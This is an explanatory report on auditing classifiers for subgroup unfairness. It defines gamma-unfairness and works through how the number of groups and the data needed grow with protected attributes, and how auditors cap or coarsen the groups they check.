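# Auditing for subgroup unfairness: how the cost grows with the number of protected attributes, and how auditors choose a few

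## What a subgroup audit checks

A subgroup audit tests whether a decision system treats some group of people differently from the population as a whole. A group may be defined by one characteristic, such as women or black people, or by a combination, such as black women or women over 60. The systems sort people into two classes. For example, a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan, a court's risk tool predicts who will be arrested again, and an employer's software picks applicants for interview. Comparing results by sex or by race is an old practice, but extending the comparison to combinations is newer. The standard formulation comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018).

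Regulations seldom specify which test to run. The EU's AI Act requires measures against bias in high-risk systems, but *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba et al., 2026) describes the Act as deliberately vague about what bias is. Developers and auditors therefore have to choose a definition, and most of the usual ones cover a single attribute at a time.

### Classifiers, protected attributes and rates

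A classifier is a rule that uses the recorded facts of a case to guess an outcome nobody has yet observed. Here the guess is always yes or no, also called "positive" or "negative". *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that people who build risk models often label the bad outcome (a default on a loan, say) as positive, which reverses the meaning of the error rates. An auditor therefore has to find out which outcome is labeled positive before interpreting those rates.

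A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which auditors look for unequal treatment. A classifier can treat ethnic groups unequally even if ethnicity is not one of its inputs, because another input, such as where a person lives, can stand in for it. Auditors therefore check the classifier's decisions rather than its inputs.

The rest of this report uses two rates. The positive classification rate of a group is the share of its members whom the classifier labels positive. If a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants, the rate is 30%. Statistical parity means that this rate is equal across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the classifier labels positive. If 400 of 1,000 defendants were not arrested again, and the risk tool had flagged 100 of those 400, the false positive rate is 25%. An auditor needs to know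 how each case turned out to compute the false positive rate, but not to check statistical parity.

Which error rate to audit depends on whom mistakes harm. Morgenstern and Roth (2021), in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation*, use jail as an example where false positives matter more, because the people most wronged are those the court should have left free. With jobs and college places, false negatives matter more, because the people wronged are qualified applicants who were turned down. The mathematics is the same for both rates once the labels are swapped. Kearns and his co-authors use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, while *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness in small groups, uses it to mean equal true positive rates.

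### The race-and-sex example

Suppose there are 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of two races and two sexes, and a rule accepts only black men and white women. Kearns and colleagues use this rule to show what a one-attribute check can miss.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
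| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The rule accepts every black man and no black woman, but an auditor who compares only races or only sexes finds a 50% acceptance rate in each group. If half the people in each combination of race and sex are unqualified, the false positive rate is also 50% for each race and each sex, but either 100% or 0% for each combination. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one side, though it can happen unintentionally.

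A court heard a case of this kind decades earlier. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, recounts *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five black women sued over a seniority system. General Motors had hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found that the system did not perpetuate past sex discrimination, because the company had been hiring women (white women) throughout. It dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another race suit against the company, and refused to consider the race and sex claims together.

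Marginal fairness is fairness checked on one protected attribute at a time, and the rule in the table satisfies it perfectly. Subgroup fairness requires the same near-equality across a much larger collection of groups, including combinations of attributes. Exact parity in every full combination implies parity on each attribute alone, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes, since the rate for women is an average of the rates for black women and white women. The table shows that parity on each attribute does not imply parity in every combination, and trained classifiers have the same problem on real data.

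However, a gap for a combination of attributes doesn't necessarily mean that the combination itself matters. Suppose four groups of equal size have acceptance rates of 60% for white men, 50% for white women, 50% for black men and 40% for black women. The overall rate is 50%. Women as a whole are 5 points below it, as are black people as a whole, and black women are 10 points below it, the sum of the two single gaps. Crenshaw made a stronger claim, that black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Audits can easily confuse the two. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built 150 synthetic datasets in which the effects of attributes only added up. They then ran a criterion common in audits of language models, which flags a combination when it fares worse than each of its attributes alone. It flagged 66 of 738 subgroups per dataset on average,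 and all of these were false positives if the aim was to find interactions. The definition in the next part measures only how far a subgroup is from the overall rate, whatever the reason, so a finding against a system is not by itself evidence of an interaction.

### The group class

Before measuring anything, the auditor has to specify which groups to check. A subgroup is a set of cases picked out by a rule that uses only protected attributes, either one or several. The group class is the set of all the subgroups the audit covers. In the set-up of Kearns and colleagues, the auditor may never see the classifier's other inputs or even know that they exist, which suits the audit of a credit score built on proprietary data.

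The simplest group class consists of conjunctions, which fix the values of some attributes and leave the others free. "Women over 60" is a conjunction, and so is "women". A broader class consists of linear threshold subgroups, which give each attribute a weight and include everyone whose weighted sum exceeds a cut-off. For example, if being black, being female and being over 60 each count for one point and the cut-off is 1.5, the subgroup is everyone to whom at least two of the three apply. Setting the weight for age to zero leaves black women, so this class can also express conjunctions. Němeček and colleagues still prefer plain conjunctions for detection, because a threshold rule may return a union of several partial groups when an auditor wants to name one disadvantaged group. A description people can recognize is useful when the finding goes to a company or a court.

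No classifier that makes mistakes can be fair to every conceivable group, because it is unfair to the set of people it misclassified. In the court example above, suppose we treat the 100 people whom the tool wrongly flagged as a group. Their false positive rate is 100%, against 25% overall, but a group defined this way would have a rate of 100% under any tool that wrongly flagged anyone. Calling the tool unfair to this group therefore only restates that it makes errors. Requiring the rules that define groups to use only protected attributes does not fully solve the problem. With enough attributes on record, almost everyone has a unique combination, and a sufficiently complex rule can come close to listing the misclassified people one by one.

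The auditor therefore fixes the group class before looking at the errors, and keeps its rules simple enough that the data can support estimates for every group they define. Where to stop adding groups is not a technical matter. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that it is unclear when to stop intersecting groups, whose number grows steeply with each added attribute. The *DeGraffenreid* court likewise feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and allowed only classes based on single attributes, which left the plaintiffs with no claim.

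### Gamma-unfairness

For each subgroup in the class, the auditor multiplies two numbers, the subgroup's size and its gap. For statistical parity the definition is:

gamma-unfairness = (subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's positive rate − overall positive rate|

A classifier is gamma-fair if no subgroup in the class scores above a chosen limit, gamma. A group that makes up 10% of the relevant population and has a gap of 20 percentage points scores 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to the group and the overall acceptance rate is 50%. At that rate the rule would accept 50 of the group's members, but it accepts 30. The missing 20 are 2% of all applicants. Everyone outside the group, taken together, has the same score, because a shortfall in one group means an equal surplus in the other.

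In the race-and-sex example, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population and has a rate 50 points from the overall rate, so each scores 0.125. Each single race or sex scores zero. Black men and white women combined make up half the population and would score 0.25, but neither a conjunction nor a linear threshold on race and sex can define that group. The auditor reports the worst score in the chosen class of groups, so adding groups to the class can raise the reported score but cannot lower it.

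In the false positive version, the score is the gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the share of all cases that are both in the subgroup and truly negative. In the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 defendants are truly negative, and the overall false positive rate is 25%. Suppose a subgroup contains 40 of those 400 and the tool wrongly flagged 18 of the 40, a rate of 45%. The gap is 20 points and the 40 defendants are 4% of all cases, so the score is 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.008, which is within a limit of 0.01. Using the subgroup's 10% share of the truly negative cases as the weight would wrongly give 0.02, which is over the limit. Němeček and colleagues state that, in general, the false positive score equals the parity score computed on the truly negative cases alone, times the proportion of all cases that are truly negative (here 0.02 × 0.4).

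### What the size weighting lets pass

A subgroup that makes up 3% of the population and has a gap of 30 points gets a weighted score of 0.009, which is within a limit of 0.01. A subgroup that makes up 45% and has a gap of 2 points gets the same score, though few people would regard the two findings as equally serious. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022), by Molina and Loiseau, makes the related criticism that a decision maker may struggle to interpret a limit on the weighted score.

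A subgroup whose share of the data is smaller than the limit passes however the classifier treats it, because no gap can exceed 100 points. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) consider this a failure of what they call minimal justice, the demand that the standard should not be lower for groups that already face disadvantage. They also find that the definition gives developers a perverse incentive not to collect more data on a group the classifier treats badly. A group whose accuracy is 70 points below the overall figure scores 0.007 if it makes up 1% of the data, and passes a limit of 0.01. If the developer collects more data on the group until it makes up 20%, and nothing else changes, it scores 0.14 and fails. The first objection stands, but the second seems to me too easily avoided to count for much against the definition,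 since an auditor can weight the sample back to the group's true share of the population.

An audit can catch some of the gaps it misses in small groups if its group class also includes the larger groups that contain them. Suppose black men and black women each make up 3% of the population and each have a gap of 30 points in the same direction. Each group scores 0.009 and passes, but black people as a whole make up 6% of the population, score 0.018 and fail. This is a reason to keep single attributes in the group class alongside the combinations.

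Kearns and colleagues defend the weight because a sample gives a poor estimate of the rate in a tiny group, so an audit must allow for group size if its results are to hold for the population. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, accept that the weight serves this purpose but object that it discounts minorities. In their example, a system gives the positive outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. Its gamma-unfairness is about 0.007 if the minority is 1% of the population and 0.147 if it is 30%, though each member has the same chance of the positive outcome in both cases. They propose comparing groups by the ratio of their rates, which here is eight to one whatever the minority's size. But ratios bring back the problem of estimating rates in tiny groups. Němeček and colleagues observe that with many attributes, the groups become so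 sparse that the result depends mostly on the smoothing constant used in the estimates.

The more recent *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* replaces the size weight with a confidence interval around each subgroup's gap, to allow for chance. It scores only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. A large gap in a small group can then get a high score if the evidence for it is strong, but a real gap still scores nothing if its interval includes zero. Small groups remain hard to protect under all these definitions, and the choice between them depends partly on which mistakes an auditor would rather make.

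### What the auditor returns

For each case, the auditor receives the protected attributes, the classifier's decision and, for a false positive audit, the true outcome. If some subgroup in the class exceeds the limit, the auditor returns that subgroup, defined by its rule, as a certificate. Anyone with the data can easily check the certificate by recomputing the subgroup's share and gap. Otherwise the auditor returns "fair", which applies to every subgroup in the class but to none outside it. For example, an auditor whose class held only the two races and the two sexes would return "fair", at any limit, for a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

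Because an auditor works from a sample, the formal definition in Kearns and colleagues uses two limits and allows a small probability of failure. For example, the limits might be 0.02 and 0.01. If the worst subgroup scores above 0.02, the auditor must, with high probability, return a certificate, which can be any subgroup that scores above 0.01. If no subgroup scores above 0.01, the auditor must return "fair". If the worst score is between the two limits, the auditor may return either answer.

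## Counting the groups before starting

A brute-force audit computes the gamma-unfairness of every subgroup in the group class. Kearns and colleagues point out that its running time is proportional to the number of groups, because each group adds one more rate to estimate. An auditor can therefore work out how long the audit will take by counting the groups in advance. The auditor needs only the attributes and their possible values to count conjunctions, but also needs the number of cases in the data to count linear threshold subgroups.

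### Yes-or-no attributes

The smallest groups that a set of attributes can define are the fully specified cells, which fix the value of every attribute. One yes-or-no attribute gives two cells, and each additional one splits every cell in two, so d attributes give 2^d cells, or 262,144 for 18 attributes.

A conjunction can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, so d binary attributes give 3^d conjunctions. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) derives the count in the same way. Race and sex, with two values each, give nine groups: the four combinations of race and sex, the two races, the two sexes and the whole population. Eighteen attributes give 387,420,489. The auditor can always skip the whole population because its gap is zero by definition.

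With 18 attributes, checking only the cells would be about 1,500 times faster. But it would miss cases like the earlier one, in which black people as a whole fail while black men and black women each pass.

The figure 2^d also appears in the literature with a different meaning. Kearns and colleagues use it to count groups like those in Facebook's hate speech policy, which protected "black women" as a class separate from black people and from women. These groups are defined only by attributes their members have, never by attributes they lack. The attributes "black" and "female" therefore define four groups: everyone, black people, women and black women. White men are not a group under this definition. Two attributes also produce four cells, but not the same four groups, so an auditor who takes 2^d from a paper needs to check whether it refers to cells or to groups of this kind.

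Many conjunctions contain no cases. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) converted 18 attributes of the Communities and Crime data to yes-or-no form. This dataset describes 1,994 US communities, and researchers use it to predict which have high rates of violent crime. Only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible cells occurred. An auditor can skip the empty groups by building the list from the cases instead of the attributes, but this is only guaranteed to shorten the list modestly. Each case belongs to 2^18 conjunctions, because for each attribute a conjunction can either specify the case's value or ignore the attribute. The 1,180 occupied cells could therefore produce up to 309 million non-empty conjunctions. The true number is lower because cells share many conjunctions, but the auditor has to build the list to find it.

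### Attributes with several values

Most protected attributes have more than two values. Of the thirteen protected statuses in the United States, usually only sex at birth and citizenship are binary (Davidson and Ravi, 2025, *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs*). For an attribute with v values, a conjunction can either specify one of them or leave the attribute free, which gives v + 1 options. The number of conjunctions is therefore the product of (v + 1) over all the attributes. A cell specifies every attribute, so the number of cells is the product of v.

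Němeček and colleagues published counts for US Census data that show how fast the product grows. Their smallest dataset has four protected attributes, with 10 age bands, 6 regions of birth, 2 sexes and 9 races. The formula gives 11 × 7 × 3 × 10 = 2,310 conjunctions, of which 1,080 are fully specified cells. The published count is 1,229, which is 2,310 minus the 1,080 cells and the whole population. The same subtraction reproduces their counts of 47,339 for six attributes and 5,772,124,799 for fourteen, so they seem to have counted only groups that leave at least one attribute free. If the cells are included, the fourteen attributes give about 5.93 billion groups.

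The paper's count of 56,008,799 groups for twelve attributes is correct only if one attribute listed with three values has two in that dataset. This is plausible because, according to the paper, some values are missing from some datasets. Two other datasets have the same eleven attributes, but one has 18,381,599 groups and the other has 11,567,699. An auditor should therefore count the values that occur in the data rather than those listed in the codebook.

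One of the fourteen-attribute datasets compares the populations of Hawaii and Maine. It has 13,837 people, so there are more than 400,000 groups per person.

The formula also depends on which conditions a conjunction can place on a single attribute. With age in ten bands, the formula counts "aged in the seventh band" but not "over 60", which covers several bands. If the auditor allows every unbroken run of bands, age has 55 options instead of 11. The formula also omits "not white", a natural group to check, because it combines eight of the nine values for race. Allowing every non-empty set of races gives 511 options instead of 10. With both changes, the four-attribute audit has 590,205 groups instead of 2,310.

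Software often stores an attribute with many values as several yes-or-no columns, one for each value. Davidson and Ravi's face-image data had 40 attributes, which became 68 columns. Applying 3^d to such columns overstates the number of groups to check. Nine race columns would give 19,683 options, but if each person has one recorded race, only 511 of them define distinct, non-empty groups. The rest are either contradictory, such as requiring someone to be both black and white, or repeat a group that another option already defines.

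### A grid of weights for real-valued attributes

Some attributes are numeric, such as income or the percentage of black residents in a community. The auditor has to divide these into bands before using them in conjunctions, but linear threshold subgroups include them directly in weighted sums. Since a weight can be any number, there are infinitely many rules, and the auditor needs a way to reduce them to a finite list.

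The simplest approach is to try only certain weights. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) did this for two attributes, the percentages of white and of black residents. They varied each weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and fixed the cut-off at zero. They report 400 groups, which implies 20 weights per attribute, although the range has 21 if both ends are included.

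A grid of 20 weights per attribute gives 20^d rules for d attributes. That is 160,000 rules for four attributes and about 2.6 × 10^23 for all 18 protected attributes in the Communities and Crime data. At one microsecond per rule, checking the 18-attribute grid would take about 8 billion years.

Some rules in the grid are duplicates because, with the cut-off at zero, only the proportions between the weights matter. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, select the same communities as weights of 0.5 and 1, so the 400 rules contain only about 250 different directions. The grid can also miss the worst group, whose weights may lie between two grid points. A finer grid narrows these gaps, but halving the step multiplies the number of rules by four with two attributes and by about 262,000 with eighteen.

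### Counting the distinct groups exactly

Auditors can count groups instead of weights. Two rules that pick out the same communities define the same group for the audit, so a finite dataset has only finitely many groups.

With two attributes, each community is a point on a graph, with its white percentage on the horizontal axis and its black percentage on the vertical axis. A rule with a cut-off of zero is a straight line through the origin, and the communities on one side of it form the group. As the line turns through a full circle, it crosses each community twice, and each crossing adds that community to the group or removes it. With 1,994 communities, that makes 2 × 1,994 = 3,988 distinct groups.

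For more attributes, the count comes from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves it by adding one case at a time. Suppose we know the number of groups for n cases and add another case. Each existing group leads to at least one group in the larger dataset. It leads to two if some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new case, because a tiny tilt then puts the case on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of groups that lead to two is the count for n cases and d − 1 attributes. Therefore:

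groups(n + 1, d) = groups(n, d) + groups(n, d − 1)

Applying this repeatedly gives the formula:

groups(n, d) = 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

Here C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For 1,994 communities and two attributes, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 1,993) = 3,988, as before. Three attributes give 3,974,044 groups, four give 2,638,767,876 and eighteen give about 6.5 × 10^41.

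The result is older than its usual name. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1966), Cover and Efron credit Steiner with the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826 and Schläfli with the general case later in the 19th century.

The formula is exact when the cases are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. With two attributes, no two communities can lie on the same line through the origin. Real data often break this condition because two communities can have identical percentages. Any group that includes one of them must also include the other, so there are fewer possible groups and the formula gives a maximum.

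With the cut-off at zero, a rule can select communities where the black percentage is more than twice the white percentage, for example, but not those where the black percentage is above 30. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) allows a free cut-off by giving every case one extra attribute that always equals 1. The weight on this attribute replaces the cut-off, so the auditor uses the same formula with d + 1 in place of d. Two attributes with a free cut-off produce up to 3,974,044 groups, about a thousand times as many as with the cut-off at zero.

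The race-and-sex example is a convenient check on the formula. Its four cells can form 16 sets, counting the empty set and the whole population. With n = 4 and a free cut-off, so that d + 1 = 3, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. No threshold can produce the other two sets, "black men and white women" and "white men and black women".

Cover extends the count to curved boundaries by treating squares and products of attributes as additional attributes. A general quadratic curve in two attributes has six coefficients, so the formula applies with d = 6. For 1,994 communities, this gives up to about 520 trillion groups. Making the rules more flexible can therefore increase the number of groups as much as adding attributes does.

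The auditor needs the groups themselves as well as their number. Cover and Efron's geometry implies a procedure for listing them. For every choice of d − 1 communities, the auditor finds the boundary that passes through the origin and all of them, then tilts it so that each chosen community falls on one side or the other, in every combination. Each side of each tilted boundary is a candidate group. For three attributes this produces about 15.9 million candidates, in which each of the 3,974,044 groups appears four times on average. With two attributes the auditor can sort the communities by angle and move the line past them one at a time.

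Half of the groups are redundant because reversing the sign of every weight swaps a group for everyone outside it, and the two have the same gamma-unfairness. For two attributes and a cut-off of zero, 1,994 scores are enough.

### The counts compared

The times in the table are for scoring every group, at one microsecond each. This is optimistic, because a program normally has to check every person in the dataset to see who belongs to a group, and the larger Census datasets have more than 100,000 people. At a millisecond per group, the 387 million conjunctions would take four and a half days instead of six and a half minutes. Some search methods don't visit every group, but they have other difficulties.

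| Group class | Attributes | Number of groups | Time at one microsecond each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified cells, yes-or-no attributes | 18 | 262,144 | 0.3 seconds |
| Conjunctions, yes-or-no attributes | 18 | 387,420,489 | 6.5 minutes |
| Conjunctions of at most three yes-or-no attributes | 18 | 7,176 | 0.007 seconds |
| Conjunctions, US Census data (published count) | 4 | 1,229 | 0.001 seconds |
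| Conjunctions, US Census data (published count) | 12 | 56,008,799 | 56 seconds |
| Conjunctions, US Census data (published count) | 14 | 5,772,124,799 | 1.6 hours |
| Thresholds, grid of 20 weights per attribute | 2 | 400 | 0.0004 seconds |
| Thresholds, grid of 20 weights per attribute | 4 | 160,000 | 0.2 seconds |
| Thresholds, grid of 20 weights per attribute | 18 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 billion years |
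| Distinct thresholds through the origin, 1,994 cases (maximum) | 2 | 3,988 | 0.004 seconds |
| Distinct thresholds through the origin, 1,994 cases (maximum) | 3 | 3,974,044 | 4 seconds |
| Distinct thresholds through the origin, 1,994 cases (maximum) | 4 | 2,638,767,876 | 44 minutes |
| Distinct thresholds through the origin, 1,994 cases (maximum) | 18 | 6.5 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^28 years |

The choice of group class matters at least as much as the number of attributes. A computer can list every conjunction of 18 yes-or-no attributes, so exponential growth in the number of groups doesn't by itself rule out a complete audit. For thresholds, the list is already long at four attributes and impractical to produce at 18.

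### Shortening the list

If the list is too long, the auditor can drop attributes, make their values coarser or limit how many attributes a group may combine.

Dropping a yes-or-no attribute divides the number of conjunctions by three, so going from 18 attributes to 8 leaves 6,561. The reduction is much greater with thresholds. Going from four attributes to three cuts the maximum number of groups for 1,994 communities by a factor of more than 600. However, the audit no longer covers the dropped attributes.

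Merging an attribute's values reduces the number of groups most when the attribute has many values. The Census records 221 places of birth, which Němeček and colleagues grouped by continent into 6. With all 221, their four-attribute example would have 73,260 conjunctions instead of 2,310. Splitting age only at 40, a boundary they take from US employment law in their 2026 paper, would reduce the 2,310 to 630. The reduction is largest for real-valued attributes. To run a method that needed discrete attributes, Kearns and colleagues split each real-valued attribute at its mean. Doing this to 18 attributes replaces up to 6.5 × 10^41 threshold groups with 387 million conjunctions, but the audit can no longer separate a community slightly above the mean from one far above it.

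The last option keeps every attribute but caps the number that a group may combine. With d yes-or-no attributes, there are C(d, k) × 2^k groups defined by exactly k of them. For 18 attributes, this gives 36 groups defined by one attribute, 612 by two and 6,528 by three, or 7,176 in total. Raising the cap to four gives 56,136 groups, and five gives 330,312. With a fixed cap, the count no longer grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Combining 100 attributes at most three at a time gives about 1.3 million groups, whereas the full list would have about 5 × 10^47.

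Limiting each group to two attributes also keeps the count manageable when thresholds define the groups. Eighteen attributes form 153 pairs. With 1,994 communities, each pair allows at most 3,988 groups bounded by a line through the origin, so checking every pair means computing at most about 610,000 scores.

Researchers already use such caps. Kim and colleagues define first-order groups by one attribute and second-order groups by two, and their training method covers all of these plus any fully specified cell that is large enough. Davidson and Ravi searched the face-image data for unfair combinations of two and three attributes. The three-attribute search took sixteen hours because their optimization program finds one unfair combination, excludes it and starts again. The 68 columns form only 52,394 pairs and triples, few enough to score directly.

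With a cap of three attributes per group, an audit of 18 attributes checks about as many groups as a full audit of 8. I think the capped audit is usually the better choice. It covers all 816 triples of attributes, while the full audit of 8 covers only 56 of them. The groups it leaves out would mostly be hard to describe to anyone, since a typical conjunction of 18 attributes specifies twelve of them.

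The size weighting in gamma-unfairness also limits which violations a cap can miss. If the attributes were independent and each split the population in half, a group that fixed seven of them would contain 1/128 of the population, or 0.8%. No such group could exceed a limit of 0.01, whatever its gap, so a cap of six would miss no violations and leave about 1.5 million groups to check. Real attributes seldom split the population so evenly. If 95% of people lack each of ten disabilities, and the disabilities are independent, the group with none of them fixes ten attributes and still contains 60% of the population. An auditor choosing a cap this way therefore has to check the group sizes in the data.

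## Checking that the data can support the groups

A computer can score millions of groups, but many of those scores may rest on a handful of people. The literature seems to disagree about how serious this is because different papers discuss different quantities. A moderate sample is enough to estimate the size-weighted score of every group at once, so Kearns and colleagues are right that, as a statistical problem, estimating rates for exponentially many groups "is not a large obstacle". The rate inside one small group is much harder to estimate, because precision depends on the number of cases in that group. Himmelreich and colleagues are therefore also right that intersectionality makes the usual fairness metrics "meaningless", because the groups are so small.

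### Estimating every weighted score at once

Suppose an auditor uses a random sample of N cases to estimate one group's share of a population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, limits the chance that the sample share misses the true share by more than t. The chance is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). With M groups, the chance of missing on at least one of them is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2Me^(−2Nt²). This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives the margin of error that holds for all M groups together:

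t = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 3^d conjunctions, and the logarithm of 3^d is about 1.1d. The number of cases needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially.

Němeček and colleagues use this argument in their 2025 paper for a measure closely related to gamma-unfairness. They take two samples, such as accepted and rejected applicants, and compare each group's share of one with its share of the other. If black women make up 10% of the accepted and 16% of the rejected, the difference is 0.06. The largest difference over all groups is the maximum subgroup discrepancy. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, its true value exceeds the measured one by no more than:

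4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

Here N is the size of the smaller sample. With δ = 0.05, which gives 90% confidence, and N = 10,000, the margin is about 0.08 for 2 attributes and 0.18 for 18. The 18 attributes define 43 million times as many groups, but the margin is only 2.3 times as wide. A margin of 0.18 is still wide in practice, and reducing it to 0.01 with 18 attributes would require about 3.2 million cases in each sample.

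An auditor needs fewer cases than the published formula gives, because it rounds the logarithm of 3 up to 2 and doubles the margin for each sample, which Hoeffding's inequality does not require. Without these two steps, the margin for 18 attributes is 0.07, and an error of 0.01 requires about 470,000 cases. Estimating gamma-unfairness takes fewer still, because the discrepancy equals gamma-unfairness divided by b(1 − b), where b is the overall acceptance rate. At a rate of 50%, the discrepancy is four times as large. If the auditor knows that rate, about 29,000 accepted and 29,000 rejected applicants are enough to estimate the gamma-unfairness of all 387 million conjunctions to within 0.01. The 1,994 communities in the Communities and Crime data are too few. Split evenly between the two classes, they give a margin of about 0.05.

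Linear threshold subgroups need a different argument because there are infinitely many weights. Kearns and colleagues use the VC dimension of the group class, which is the largest number of cases the groups can split in every possible way. With two attributes and a free cut-off, the VC dimension is three. Four cases are too many, as in the race-and-sex example, where thresholds produced only 14 of the 16 possible sets. With d attributes it is d + 1, so the data requirement again grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes. Their theorem adds the VC dimension of the classifier's model class so the result also covers classifiers trained on the same data. An auditor who tests a finished classifier on fresh cases can leave that term out.

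These results depend on weighting by group size. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, an error of 0.01 in the weighted score corresponds to an error of 100 percentage points in the group's rate. An auditor who knows every weighted score to within 0.01 can therefore still have no information about how the classifier treats that group.

### Estimating the rate in one group

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of people overall, and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 10 points in one group. If the auditor knows the overall rate precisely, the number of group members needed is approximately:

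n = (z₁ + z₂)² × p(1 − p) / gap²

Here p is the overall rate, z₁ is 1.96 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). The result is 2.8² × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 125 cases, all of which have to belong to the group. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 12,500 people to include 125 of its members.

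Testing many groups raises the number of cases needed in each. If a classifier treats everyone alike and the auditor tests 10,000 groups at the 5% level, about 500 of them will look unfair by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z₁ to 4.56 and the requirement to about 470 cases per group. For all 387 million conjunctions of 18 attributes, the requirement rises to about 850 cases per group. The table shows the smallest gap from a rate of 20%, in percentage points, that an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting. The approximation is rough for the smallest groups.

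| Cases in the group | Testing 1 group | Testing 10,000 groups | Testing 387 million groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 31 | 41 |
| 125 | 10 | 19 | 26 |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

Adding groups to the audit increases the error much less than making the groups smaller does. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for their fairness measure, where the error depends on the ratio of the logarithm of the number of groups to the size of the smallest group. Squaring the number of groups therefore has the same effect on the error as halving the size of the smallest group.

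Adding attributes makes groups more numerous and smaller. In the Communities and Crime data, more than 99% of the 262,144 cells are empty. The 1,180 occupied cells contain 1.7 communities on average, and no test can find a gap in a group of two. Groups defined by only a few attributes are larger, but they also shrink quickly with each added attribute. If the attributes were independent and each split the communities in half, a group defined by two attributes would have about 500 members and one defined by three about 250. An audit of all 7,176 groups defined by up to three attributes needs about 460 cases per group to detect a 10-point gap, so it could detect one in the two-attribute groups but would often miss one in the three-attribute groups.

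Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. These define 2,592 fully specified groups, not counting age. Even if all the groups were the same size, a dataset would need 324,000 people to have 125 in each.

Audits of error rates have even less data, because each rate includes only the cases with the relevant true outcome. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a training set of 4,522 people had an average of 20 cases per group, but only 5 with the positive outcome. The auditor should therefore count those cases in each group before looking at the classifier's decisions.

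Small samples also distort the worst group's score. Suppose a classifier flags everyone with the same 20% probability, and the auditor examines 10,000 separate groups of 50 people. By chance alone, the highest rate in any group will probably be above 40%. An auditor who reports the worst group without correction is therefore likely to overstate the gap, or to report one that doesn't exist. One remedy is to search for the worst group in one part of the data and measure its gap in another.

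### The smallest group in which a gap can show

For some groups, even the most extreme result is not enough evidence of a violation. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated where this happens. Their test compares a group's rate with the rate of everyone outside it. If there are at least 30 accepted and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which first treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible, then updates them using the observed counts. It draws many pairs of rates from the updated distribution and finds the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If that range excludes zero, the auditor records a violation.

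When the classifier rejects 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six rejections to count as disadvantaged. At a 50% rejection rate, it needs nine. At 90%, a group must have at least 35 members, and a group of exactly 35 counts only if all of them are rejected. Even if the classifier treats the group like everyone else, the probability of 35 rejections in a row is 0.9^35, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off for each direction of a 5% test. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 groups raises the minimum to about 120 members. The problem is most severe for highly selective decisions, such as hiring for a popular job, where nearly everyone is rejected.

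In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) uses the term resolution limit of fairness for the smallest disparity that can be detected in a group of a given size. Ferrara describes groups below a certain size as being in a "no-power zone", where no result could establish a disparity.

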